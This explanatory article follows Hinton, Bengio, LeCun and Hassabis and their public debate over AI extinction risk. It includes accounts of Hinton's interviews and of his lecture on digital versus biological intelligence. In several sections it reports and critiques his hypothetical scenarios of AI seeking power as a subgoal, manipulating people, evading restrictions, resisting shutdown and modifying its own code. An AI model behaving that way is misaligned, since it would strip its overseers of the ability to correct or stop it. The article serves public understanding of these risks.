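# AI pioneers on television: Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis on the risk of human extinction

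## The scientists, their prizes and the warning they gave

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis are four of the scientists most responsible for today's artificial intelligence (AI). Since the spring of 2023 they have argued in public, largely in television, radio and podcast interviews, about whether the technology could one day kill everyone. Three of them shared a prize for the same line of research, so their disagreement is hard to blame on one side not knowing how the machines work.

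### Four careers

Hinton, the eldest, studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and went to Edinburgh in 1972 for a doctorate in AI. He wanted to know how the brain works, and he bet on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Almost nobody in the field shared the bet. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and their colleagues took it as proof that such devices were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy," Hinton recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM. In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, gave up on neural networks at about the time Hinton arrived. Hinton kept promising him that if he had nothing working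 in six months he would switch to the rival approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for the machine to follow, and then needing another six months.

LeCun found Hinton's papers as a student in France, including one that, he says, used coded language to get round the taboo on neural networks. He worked in Hinton's laboratory, then moved to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and later became a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook. His main contribution is the convolutional network, which runs the same small feature detector over every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part. In the late 1980s he was the first to train one on pictures of handwritten digits.

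Bengio earned his degrees at McGill University in Montreal and overlapped with LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. His work there and afterwards was mostly on sequences, especially language. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and built up Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

Hassabis belongs to a younger generation than the other three. He took his doctorate at University College London in 2009 (Swiss Chemical Society, 2024) and heads Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. His reputation depends more than theirs on a single finished system, AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

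### How a neural network learns

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A person writes only the learning procedure, and the program extracts the patterns from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes out the steps. Each unit in the network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which records the strength of that connection, then adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning negative sums into zero. Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights.

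Backpropagation is the method that works out how each weight should change to reduce a network's errors. Suppose a network has one input, 2, and one weight, 0.5, so that its output is 1, but the right answer is 3. The error is the square of the difference, which is 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. Increasing the weight by a twentieth of 8 brings it to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and lowers the error to 1.44. With enough repetition, the weight settles at 1.5, which gives the right answer.

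Real networks have middle layers, and the units in them have no target outputs. Backpropagation solves this by starting at the output and working back towards the input. Suppose the input *x* passes through a weight *a* and then a weight *b*, so that the output is *b* × *a* × *x*. The slope for *a* is then 2 × (output − target) × *b* × *x*, so the error at the output is multiplied by *b* as it passes back to *a*. The same rule works for billions of weights.

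The middle layers matter because Minsky and Papert had proved that a network with only one adjustable layer cannot work out something as simple as whether two inputs are the same. They did not prove that deeper networks would fail too, as Hinton pointed out to the University of Edinburgh, but nobody at the time of their proof knew how to train them. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train them, and that the middle layers came to represent useful features of the data that no one had specified. Credit for backpropagation is shared more widely than television introductions suggest. Hinton has said the basic idea was Rumelhart's. The mathematics goes back to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, and LeCun had an early version of his own.

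Acceptance took another quarter of a century. Critics expected large networks to get stuck in mediocre solutions. Researchers had no theorem to refute this, but their experiments did. "You make those networks bigger and bigger and they work better and better," LeCun told Communications of the ACM. Acceptance also depended on faster chips and much larger datasets. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, and the rest of the field adopted their approach.

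### From networks to chatbots

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Bengio published a forerunner in 2000. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words used in similar ways end up with similar lists. From the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word. During training, the error depends on how little probability the network gave the true next word. The error is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and so on. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce this error over an enormous body of text. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and starts again.

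Current models also rely on attention, which measures how similar two lists of numbers are so that the network can find which earlier words are relevant to the current one. Bengio's group introduced a form of it. Hinton sees a small irony in the use of attention, because the perceptrons of the 1960s could not compare two things. Companies turn such a model into a chatbot like ChatGPT by training it further on good answers and people's ratings. It becomes an agent if they also let it run programs or use websites to pursue a goal.

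People write the code that tells a network how to learn, but what it learns comes from the data, a point that recurs in the later argument about danger. "It's not something that anybody programmed," Hinton said in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (December 2024). Engineers can read every weight in a model and still not know what it will do in a new situation.

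### What the prizes were for

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun joint winners of the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for breakthroughs that had made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). It listed backpropagation and the 2012 image work for Hinton, language modelling and sequences for Bengio, and convolutional networks for LeCun. It also praised all three for staying with neural networks in the early 2000s, when few others did. Google, which employed Hinton at the time, funded the $1 million prize.

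Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, jointly with John Hopfield of Princeton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) that Hopfield borrowed the mathematics of magnetic materials, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet and the whole arrangement has an energy. He set the connections in his network so that stored images had low energy. Given a damaged image, the network changes its units step by step to lower the energy, until it reaches the stored image most like the damaged one. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski built on this by inventing the Boltzmann machine, which learns what is typical of a set of examples and can then produce new ones of the same kind.

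The Academy credited Hinton with helping to start the present boom in machine learning, but the invention it described at length was the Boltzmann machine. Four months before the prize, he had summed up Boltzmann machines for the University of Edinburgh as "a great idea that never worked that well". Today's language models are trained with backpropagation instead.

The chemistry prize followed a day later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) reports that half went to David Baker, who designs new proteins, and half to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for predicting the structure of existing ones. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and chemists had tried since the 1970s to work out the shape from the chain. Hassabis and Jumper presented AlphaFold2 in 2020. It has since predicted the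 structure of virtually all 200 million known proteins, and more than two million people in 190 countries have used it, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024).

These prizes all honour inventions, not work on the risks of AI. How much an inventor's standing should count in judging their forecasts about the invention is a separate question.

### The "godfathers"

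Newspapers and broadcasters often call Hinton "the godfather of AI". The name is older than his warnings. The Canadian magazine *Maclean's* was already calling him the "godfather" of deep learning in March 2016, and after the Turing Award the press extended the title to all three winners. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg's headline on one version of the wire story was *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019), and the technology site BGR used *The ‘godfathers of AI’ just won this year’s Turing Award* (2019). ACM's own headline used a similar phrase, "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". It is unclear who first used the word "godfather". Hassabis is not one of the godfathers, and some researchers object to the label altogether. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German pioneer of neural networks, has long complained that Hinton and his circle gave too little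 credit to earlier work, including that of Werbos and of Shun-ichi Amari in the 1970s.

### Which danger?

In the 2019 profile, the three godfathers worried about AI but not about extinction. Hinton feared the misuse of autonomous weapons. LeCun thought governments might use AI systems to track people and companies might ignore bias in their algorithms. Bengio had just helped write the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. He thought human-level AI "might take a very long time", and LeCun said the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat.

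All of those are cases of people doing harm with a tool or failing to look after one. The warnings that began in 2023 are about the machines themselves taking over. In his Nobel interview, Hinton described this as the longer-term danger and said the short-term danger is misuse: "People are still in charge, but they're misusing it." He had in mind fake videos made to corrupt elections, more convincing fraudulent emails, and a virus designed by "one crazy person".

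He also put job losses in the short-term group, but they don't fit well there, because an employer who replaces clerks with software is using it as intended. Job loss is better treated as a separate risk from both misuse and takeover.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. *Extinction risk* is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The two often come up together in interviews, but people might lose control and live on under arrangements they did not choose. A plague engineered with AI could also, in principle, kill everyone while people still controlled their AI systems. Hinton's division of the risks would count that as misuse.

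Two further terms describe how capable a system is, not whether it is dangerous. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most mental tasks. Speakers set different thresholds for it, so their predicted dates for AGI are hard to compare. *Superintelligence* means AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

Interviews run these risks together, and interviewers' carelessness is only part of the reason. When the Nobel interviewer asked Hinton for the greatest risks, he listed jobs, fake videos, cyber-attacks, viruses and racial bias before AI takeover. A viewer who then hears a percentage has to work out which risk it refers to. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that in public he concentrates on the existential threat because people already recognise the others, while many dismissed this one as science fiction.

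### The sentence they signed, and the one who did not

On 30 May 2023, a few weeks after Hinton left Google, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety released the shortest version of the warning, a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declare that the world should treat reducing the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested using a single sentence because he thought it would attract broader agreement than a long letter.

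Hundreds of people signed the warning, including more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most advanced systems. Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed it, but LeCun did not.

Because the sentence is so broad, a signature shows little about the signer's views. The sentence gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how extinction would come about, and proposes no policy. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two can both sign it in good conscience.

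Some critics suspected company heads of using the warning to advertise the power of their own products, or of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped by established firms to keep competitors out. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from people who had put billions into the companies concerned. The suspicion about motives is somewhat plausible for Hassabis, who runs a laboratory, but much less so for Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who had just left his job at Google. Others, including Human Rights Watch, wanted attention on harms already happening. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

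Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed the warning and LeCun refused, but all four hold different positions. Hinton believes that machines more intelligent than people are coming and that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of them. Bengio fears autonomous systems with goals of their own, and thinks companies are building them before anyone knows how to make them safe. LeCun calls the talk of extinction ridiculous because he thinks today's systems don't understand the world well enough to pose such a danger. Hassabis thinks the risk is real but the technology is still worth building if its builders take enough care.

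## Hinton's exit from Google and his 2023 interviews

In 2021 Hinton told the graduating class of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that autonomous weapons frightened him far more than robots taking over, "which I think is a very long way off". CNN quoted the speech on 1 May 2023, the day he confirmed that he had left Google to talk about the dangers of AI. By then he had changed his mind about how far off a takeover might be, and he explained why in a series of interviews over the following months.

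### An interview from inside Google

Hinton gave the first of these interviews while he still worked at Google. Brook Silva-Braga of the American network CBS recorded it on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to a video description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). CBS (2023) lists 25 March as the air date. Hinton was 75 and had worked part-time at Google for a decade, since the company bought his start-up for $44 million.

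On CBS, Hinton compared AI with the industrial revolution, electricity "or maybe the wheel" (University of Toronto, *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*, 2023). He had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now expected it in 20 or fewer. When Silva-Braga asked whether five years was a silly guess, Hinton wouldn't completely rule it out.

The dangers Hinton brought up himself came mostly from people. He thought Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them, and he did not want "big for-profit companies to decide what is true" (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). He also thought computers might soon have ideas for improving themselves, and that someone ought to think hard about how to control that. He said only that the end of humanity was "not inconceivable". The only remedy he offered was sensible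 development, and he doubted that the political system would make everybody act sensibly.

### Why he left

Hinton gave Google notice in April, according to the New York Times, as cited in SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). Late that month he talked to Times reporter Cade Metz, and the paper published the story on 1 May. In it, Hinton said he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so.

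In the Times, Hinton put more ordinary risks ahead of extinction. Fake pictures, videos and text might leave people unable to tell what is true, jobs might disappear, and "bad actors" would find uses for the technology that would be hard to prevent. He worried that the race between Google and Microsoft would be impossible to stop. He treated the possibility that AI might eliminate humanity as a more distant risk. He said companies should not build bigger systems until they knew whether they could control them, and suggested that some form of global regulation might be necessary.

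Hinton objected to one point in the story the same day. "Cade Metz implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google," he wrote on Twitter, in a post that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* reproduces. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly". In a follow-up that the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes, he praised the paper's reporters and said he was "just correcting a nuance".

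The fullest account of Hinton's reasons comes from Ben Lazarus of the British magazine The Spectator, who met him at his home in north London ten minutes after the news broke. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) reports that Hinton called his reasons "complicated". At 75, he was finding technical work harder because he could no longer hold all the fine details in his head. He wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been so far, and thought people would believe him more readily if he didn't work there. He also thought that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself, even if it never tells him what to say.

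On air he gave much the same reasons, though usually one at a time. He told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire. On the American public broadcaster PBS, Geoff Bennett asked what he could now express that he couldn't before. He replied that Google had never stopped him from expressing it, but that employees "tend to self-censor", according to the NewsHour transcript published by Bennett and Cuevas. Four days later, Hari Sreenivasan asked him a similar question on Amanpour and Company, and he answered "Not much, really". He thought it dishonest to take a company's money and ignore its interests. He said the story that he had left because Google was doing bad things was "more or less the opposite of the truth", according to PBS's transcript, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023).

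Hinton praised Google's earlier restraint but said competition had ended it. He told Lazarus that Google had owned chatbots for a long time and had behaved responsibly by not releasing them, which he said only a company in the lead could do. Once Microsoft had ChatGPT, he said, "Google had to put these things out there." The Times likewise reported that he had considered Google a "proper steward" until the previous year. Google had released its own chatbot, Bard, in March, before he resigned.

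Several headlines linked Hinton's departure so closely to his warnings that a reader could think he was warning about Google. One was the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, although the article reported his view that the company had been "very responsible". Hinton added a little to the confusion on 2 May, when he told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", a phrase usually used for exposing an employer. He had no secrets about Google to reveal. Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* is more exact because she describes him as blowing the whistle on the technology.

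### Nine days in May

The BBC interviewed Hinton on the Monday the Times story appeared. He said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, "but I think they soon may be". He said GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, already knew far more than any one person, though it reasoned less well. Asked about bad actors, he described what he called a nightmare scenario, in which someone like Putin gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals, or intermediate aims, and the robots conclude that they need more power. This scenario combines human misuse of AI with AI takeover, two risks he would later distinguish in his Nobel interview. He said he was an expert on the science and not on policy, and that governments had a duty to make sure companies thought hard about how to stop AI "going rogue".

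The next day Jake Tapper of CNN asked him how AI could kill humans. Hinton replied that a system much smarter than people would have learned manipulation from them and would know how to program, so it would find ways round any restrictions and get people to do what it wanted. He added that there are few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. He does not explain how anyone would die anywhere in the transcript of the exchange (CNN, 2023). He also said, "I don't have the solutions, I wish I did."

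He was also on public radio that day, with Marco Werman of The World. KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'* reports that he again put manipulation first, because the systems would have learned it "by reading everything on the web". But he left open whether they would have goals of their own that would lead them to manipulate people. He also spoke at length about the benefits, saying that a patient would rather see a doctor who had seen 100 million patients than one who had seen a few thousand, and that AI would fairly soon provide that.

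On the PBS NewsHour on 5 May, Hinton gave his clearest explanation of why a machine would seek power. He said that if people give a system a goal and let it set subgoals, much as someone going to the airport first finds a taxi, it will notice that getting more control makes nearly all its other subgoals easier. If it is cleverer than people and has read Machiavelli and every novel, it may talk them into handing control over. Hinton compared people in that position to a two-year-old whom an adult asks to choose between peas and cauliflower, and who doesn't realise he could refuse both. The argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious, and Hinton refused to let Bennett, his interviewer, bring sentience into it.

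The argument is weakest in the step from noticing that power is useful to seeking it. More power would help most people with most of their aims, yet most people don't try to seize it. On television Hinton hedged this step, calling it a "worry" that a system "might" start manipulating people. He was less careful when he told Lazarus that machines will "immediately derive" the subgoal of getting more power. He also gave Lazarus an argument from evolution. If several AGIs exist and one starts copying itself, the one that copies itself best will displace the rest, and being kind to humans may not help it do so. This depends on an AGI getting the idea of copying itself, and Hinton presented it as a conditional.

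At a conference that month, Hinton argued that a program could do serious harm without a body. Systems unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers", he said, according to MIT Sloan. He pointed out that a person can cause an invasion of a building in Washington without going there, by manipulating others.

By 9 May, when he appeared on Amanpour and Company, Hinton was distinguishing between the risks of AI. When his interviewer, Sreenivasan, turned to fake news, Hinton said "the main thing I'm talking about" was the risk of superintelligence taking control. He came closest to describing extinction on this programme, where he said it was possible that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, and that in a few hundred years there will be no people, only digital intelligences. He would not call himself an optimist or a pessimist about it. He compared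 predicting the future to looking into fog, which is clear for a short distance and then becomes a wall, and he put the wall at about five years.

### What he wanted done

Hinton rejected a pause in AI development, the remedy that got the most attention that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Elon Musk backed, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Hinton did not and gave different interviewers different reasons. He told Tapper that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. He told Werman that inspectors can verify a ban on nuclear tests but could hardly find out whether someone was doing AI research in secret, and that developing the systems was also the way to find out what was wrong with them. On the NewsHour he said it would be a big mistake to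 stop, because the technology would do so much good in medicine, solar panels and predicting floods.

Hinton's claim that stopping would be a mistake seems to clash with his advice in the Times the same week that companies should not scale up further until they understood whether they could control the result. Both are about what ought to happen, so they are hard to reconcile even if he was otherwise telling broadcasters what he thought companies would do.

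Hinton's own proposals were mainly to put more money and effort into addressing AI's dangers. On Amanpour and Company, he estimated that about 99 percent of spending went on making AI more powerful and 1 percent on its dangers, and said "it should be more like 50-50". He gave the figures as a rough impression, without a source. On the same programme he suggested treating fake videos like counterfeit money, with ten years in jail for anyone who makes a video with AI and doesn't say so. He said he had put the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders the week before and that Sanders liked it.

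Hinton trusted the companies more than the state to prevent an AI takeover. Tapper asked whether technology firms had too much money and power at stake to be part of the solution, and Hinton replied that they were the people most likely to see how to keep AI under control. A week later he told Sreenivasan that control has to come from many small experiments on systems as they are being built, which only the developers can run. "I don't think you can leave it to philosophers," he said. This is a good argument about who has the knowledge, but it doesn't answer Tapper's question about incentives. A company able to run the experiments may still prefer to spend the money on a better chatbot, as Hinton's own 99 to 1 estimate roughly implies.

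He was more hopeful about governments cooperating. He argued that nobody in Washington or Beijing wants machines to take over, just as nobody wanted nuclear war, which the two sides in the Cold War cooperated to avoid. He didn't say what kind of cooperation he had in mind. He objected to a pause because he thought China wouldn't keep to it and nobody could check, and a treaty limiting dangerous systems would face the same problem. Cooperation on research into controlling AI might not, because a country gains little by hiding a method that stops another country's AI from taking over the world.

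### What changed his mind

"I have suddenly switched my views," Hinton said of machine intelligence in an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried on 4 May. He had changed his mind about when AI would surpass the human brain. In an earlier University of Toronto interview, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he already expected this to happen eventually, though he thought that understanding jokes could take time.

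Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks, he believed that brains were better than digital systems. On Amanpour and Company he named three things that had changed his mind. First, a year or two earlier he had tried PaLM, a large language model built by Google, and found that it could explain why his jokes were funny, which he had been using as a test of whether a machine really understood. Second, ChatGPT knew a great deal with only about a trillion connections, while the brain has 100 trillion. Third, he had realised only a couple of months earlier that identical copies of a digital system can share what each has learned, which brains cannot do.

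Hinton must have come to the third of these realisations at about the time of the CBS interview, so he had already revised his timing, and said so on television, before he resigned from Google. He gave his earlier estimate as 20 to 50 years on CBS and as 30 to 50 years or longer in the Times, perhaps because he was talking about "general purpose" AI in the first and about machines smarter than people in the second. He told Lazarus that his new forecast was "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". He based these figures on how surprised he was, not on a calculation, and someone less impressed by a machine that explains jokes could have seen the same chatbots and revised much less.

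### 60 Minutes

On 8 October 2023 the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast Scott Pelley's interview with Hinton. CBS showed it again in 2024, and CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) is the transcript of that version. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued with Hinton for three decades, quoted most of the original in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* to dispute it line by line. Comparing his quotations with the transcript shows that CBS updated its narration but left Hinton's 2023 answers unchanged.

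Hinton repeated his claim that people may soon share the world with things more intelligent than themselves, and said he couldn't see "a path that guarantees safety". He thought AI might well reason better than people in five years, or by October 2028. When Pelley asked about the risks, however, Hinton began with unemployment and a whole class of people whom nobody values much. Pelley's narration added fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots. Takeover came up only when Pelley asked why people had to get AI right. "I'm not saying it will happen," Hinton said, but nobody knew how to stop machines ever wanting to take over. He also said machines might escape control by writing code to modify themselves, a possibility he had only touched on in March.

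Takeover was Hinton's main subject in May but came second in October, partly because Pelley asked about risks in general and Hinton had often listed them before. He had also singled out takeover deliberately in May, partly because, as he told the NewsHour, he thought countries might cooperate on it. His emphasis in the spring is therefore weak evidence that he thought takeover more likely than the other harms. He stayed vague about likelihood all year. When Lazarus pressed him for a figure, he said 50 percent, but explained that anyone should say that when they have two alternatives and very little idea which is right.

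Hinton's public position had changed in two ways since May. He had told both PBS interviewers that talk of sentience only confused matters, but when Pelley asked whether AI systems would become conscious, he said "Oh, yes", they would in time. He also called for a world treaty to ban military robots, although he had said on CNN that countries would find it very hard to agree about wars with robots. His other proposals were experiments to understand AI and regulation by governments.

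### Did he regret it?

The Times reported that part of Hinton regretted his life's work. He told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Other outlets left out the word "part". Prakash's headline said Hinton regretted his life's work, and the BBC reported that he "now regretted his work". The headline in the newsletter The Batch, *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, could also mislead readers into thinking he regretted something about Google.

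Hinton denied this on the day the Times story appeared. He told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets", and gave the same excuse, this time as a reason for having none. Until very recently, he said, the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant and doubtful. He said the decision to work on AI may have turned out badly but was wise when he made it. In a later Computerworld interview, which the blogger paserbyp (2023) copied out, he said the Times reporter had "tried very hard" to get him to voice regrets and that he had conceded "slight regrets".

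By the time of the 60 Minutes interview, Hinton had been denying serious regret for five months. Pelley says in his narration that Hinton told him he had none because of AI's potential for good, but the transcript contains no such sentence from Hinton himself. *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, CBS News' own article on the interview, gives that potential as only part of the reason.

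In a later interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, Hinton said he regrets how things have turned out, but doesn't feel the regret of having done something he knew was wrong. He said he would do the same again with the knowledge he had then.

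## Hinton's argument that digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence

In the months after he left Google, Hinton turned the reasons he had given interviewers into a lecture on whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence. He gave it at Oxford on 19 February 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), and was still giving it in 2025. By digital intelligence he means intelligence stored as weights, which engineers can copy exactly from one machine to another. Biological intelligence belongs to one particular brain and dies with it. Together with what he said on television, the argument runs as follows:

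1. Engineers can copy a digital system's weights exactly, so thousands of copies can learn from different data and pool the result. Brains can pass on knowledge only through slow channels such as speech.
2. Chatbots hold far more knowledge in about a trillion connections than a person holds in about 100 trillion, which suggests that they have a better way of learning.
3. Predicting the next word really well requires understanding, so chatbots understand.
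4. A capable system with goals will find that getting more control helps it reach them.
5. Such a system could persuade people not to switch it off.

Hinton uses the claims about copying, knowledge and understanding to argue that machines will outdo people, and those about control and persuasion to argue that this would be dangerous. Someone can accept the first argument without the second. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that LeCun, for example, expects machines to become cleverer than people but still obey them. Hinton is surer of the machines' abilities than of their motives. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he wrote that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains are, but about takeover he wrote only that people would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence if it ever wanted control.

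### Mortal computation

A digital chip handles everything as exact ones and zeros. Keeping them exact takes precise manufacturing and a lot of electricity, but it lets the same program give the same result on any machine. Hinton therefore calls a digital model immortal. Even if every computer running it were destroyed, someone with the weights on tape could build new computers and start it again. Brown quotes him in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* as telling a conference in May 2023 that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us".

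The alternative is analog hardware, which uses physical processes to do arithmetic. If the weight is a component's conductance (how easily it lets current through) and the input is a voltage, the current that flows equals the input multiplied by the weight. This can take far less energy than multiplying the numbers digit by digit. But no two analog chips are quite alike. A component designed to multiply by 0.50 might really multiply by 0.47, and a chip that learns from examples will settle on weights that suit its own irregularities. The same weights would give wrong answers on another chip. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware, and he thinks brains work this way. A younger machine can learn to imitate the older one's outputs before it fails, as a pupil imitates a teacher, but in his abstract Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

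Backpropagation doesn't suit such hardware. To work out how each weight affected the error, it needs perfect knowledge of the calculation the network has just done, as *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains, and nobody has that for a chip full of small faults. In November 2022 Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which can do without it. Each layer of the network has a "goodness", the sum of the squares of its units' outputs, so a layer with outputs 1 and 2 has a goodness of 5. The network processes a real example, and each layer adjusts its own weights to raise its goodness. Then the network processes a fake example, and each layer adjusts its weights to lower its goodness. No error travels back from the output. Hinton's reason was partly biological, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), since there is no convincing evidence that the brain's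 cortex sends errors backwards as backpropagation does.

The early tests of Forward-Forward were small, such as recognising handwritten digits. A year after proposing it, Hinton wrote in the abstract that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". Forward-Forward, his own brain-like method, had not caught up with backpropagation, which probably helped to change his mind about brains, although on air he talked more about copying. His wording allows for a better analog method to be found. If one worked at scale, digital systems would lose one of the two advantages he claims for them, though they could still share what they learn.

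Hinton accepts that brains use less energy than digital computers. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while the chips that train a large model need the output of a sizeable power plant. Brains also grow, whereas advanced chips come from a few extremely precise factories. He has joked that characters in literature give up immortality for love, while computer scientists would do it for low energy use and easy fabrication. His conclusion that digital computation is better is therefore conditional, and *Frontiers of AI*, justunsix's notes from a 2025 talk in Toronto, records the condition as "if energy is available". Hinton is not claiming that machines learn more than brains for each unit of energy.

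### How copies pool what they learn

A network with a single weight shows why copying matters. Suppose two copies both start with a weight of 0.5. One is trained on the input 2, for which the right answer is 3, and the slope of its squared error is −8. The other is trained on the input 1, for which the right answer is 1.5, and its slope is −2. The copies average the slopes to get −5, and both raise the weight by a twentieth of 5, to 0.75. The first copy's answer for the input 1 improves from 0.5 to 0.75, although it was never trained on that input. A single network trained on both examples at once would make the same change.

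The rule works just as well for ten thousand copies and a trillion weights, but it can't work for two people, because no connection in one brain corresponds to a particular connection in another. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarises talks, Hinton asked students at Queen's University in Canada to imagine a thousand people who each take one course and share weights as they go. After a few years, all of them would know the content of all thousand courses.

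Hinton has estimated how much more information digital models can share than people can. In a lecture in Hobart in January 2026, he said that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while two digital copies can share a billion bits by averaging their weights, a factor of ten million (according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). On the Big Technology podcast he used the example of a larger model with a trillion connections, whose copies exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). At 100 bits per sentence, that is ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every second nonstop would need almost four months to convey the billion bits and more than 300 years to convey the trillion.

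These figures measure how much information is sent, not how much anyone learns from it. Most of the trillion numbers in an exchange are tiny adjustments, whereas a few words such as "The bridge is out" can save a driver's life because the driver already knows about bridges and rivers. Hinton himself estimates that digital copies share information millions or billions of times more efficiently than people, but that chatbots know only thousands of times more than any one person. Ten thousand copies also do not learn ten thousand times as fast as one, because many of them produce much the same change.

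People also have ways around the limits on how quickly they can share knowledge. An author writes a book once and a million people can read it, and a hospital can draw on fifty specialists without any of them knowing what the others know. These methods weaken the contrast between a chatbot and humanity as a whole, but they do much less to weaken the contrast between a chatbot and one person. Hinton's point that no single human mind could hold all fifty specialisms still stands, and a mind that did might notice connections the specialists miss.

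### A trillion connections against 100 trillion

Hinton also infers from the number of connections that machines learn better than people. On 60 Minutes he said that a chatbot knows far more than a person does with a hundredth of the connections, "which suggests it's got a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". But when asked whether AI systems are better at learning than the human mind, he said only, "I think they may be".

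In his annotated transcript of the programme, Marcus objected that the two kinds of connection are too different for their numbers to be compared. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and it matters which types a connection joins, but chatbots have no equivalent. He also doubted that chatbots have knowledge in the human sense, and applied a military saying to them, "Frequently wrong, never in doubt." One had falsely announced that Elon Musk died in a car crash, and another that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta.

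The inference has a further weakness, which is that people learn from much less text. A person who lives for 80 years lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, and so has some 40,000 connections for every second of life. A brain with that much room and so little experience has no need to pack its knowledge tightly. A chatbot is in the opposite position, with more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes and relatively few connections to hold it. Knowledge per connection may therefore show only how full a system is. By that measure a method that learned brilliantly from very little experience would look poor. (LeCun calculates that a small child takes in at least as much data through the eyes as a chatbot gets from text, so people may be frugal only with words.)

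Hinton's claims about copying also weaken his inference. On Amanpour and Company he said that the ability to pool learning is why ChatGPT can learn thousands of times more than a person. If pooling explains how much chatbots know, they may know more because they have had many more examples, and their knowledge is not additional evidence that they learn better from each one.

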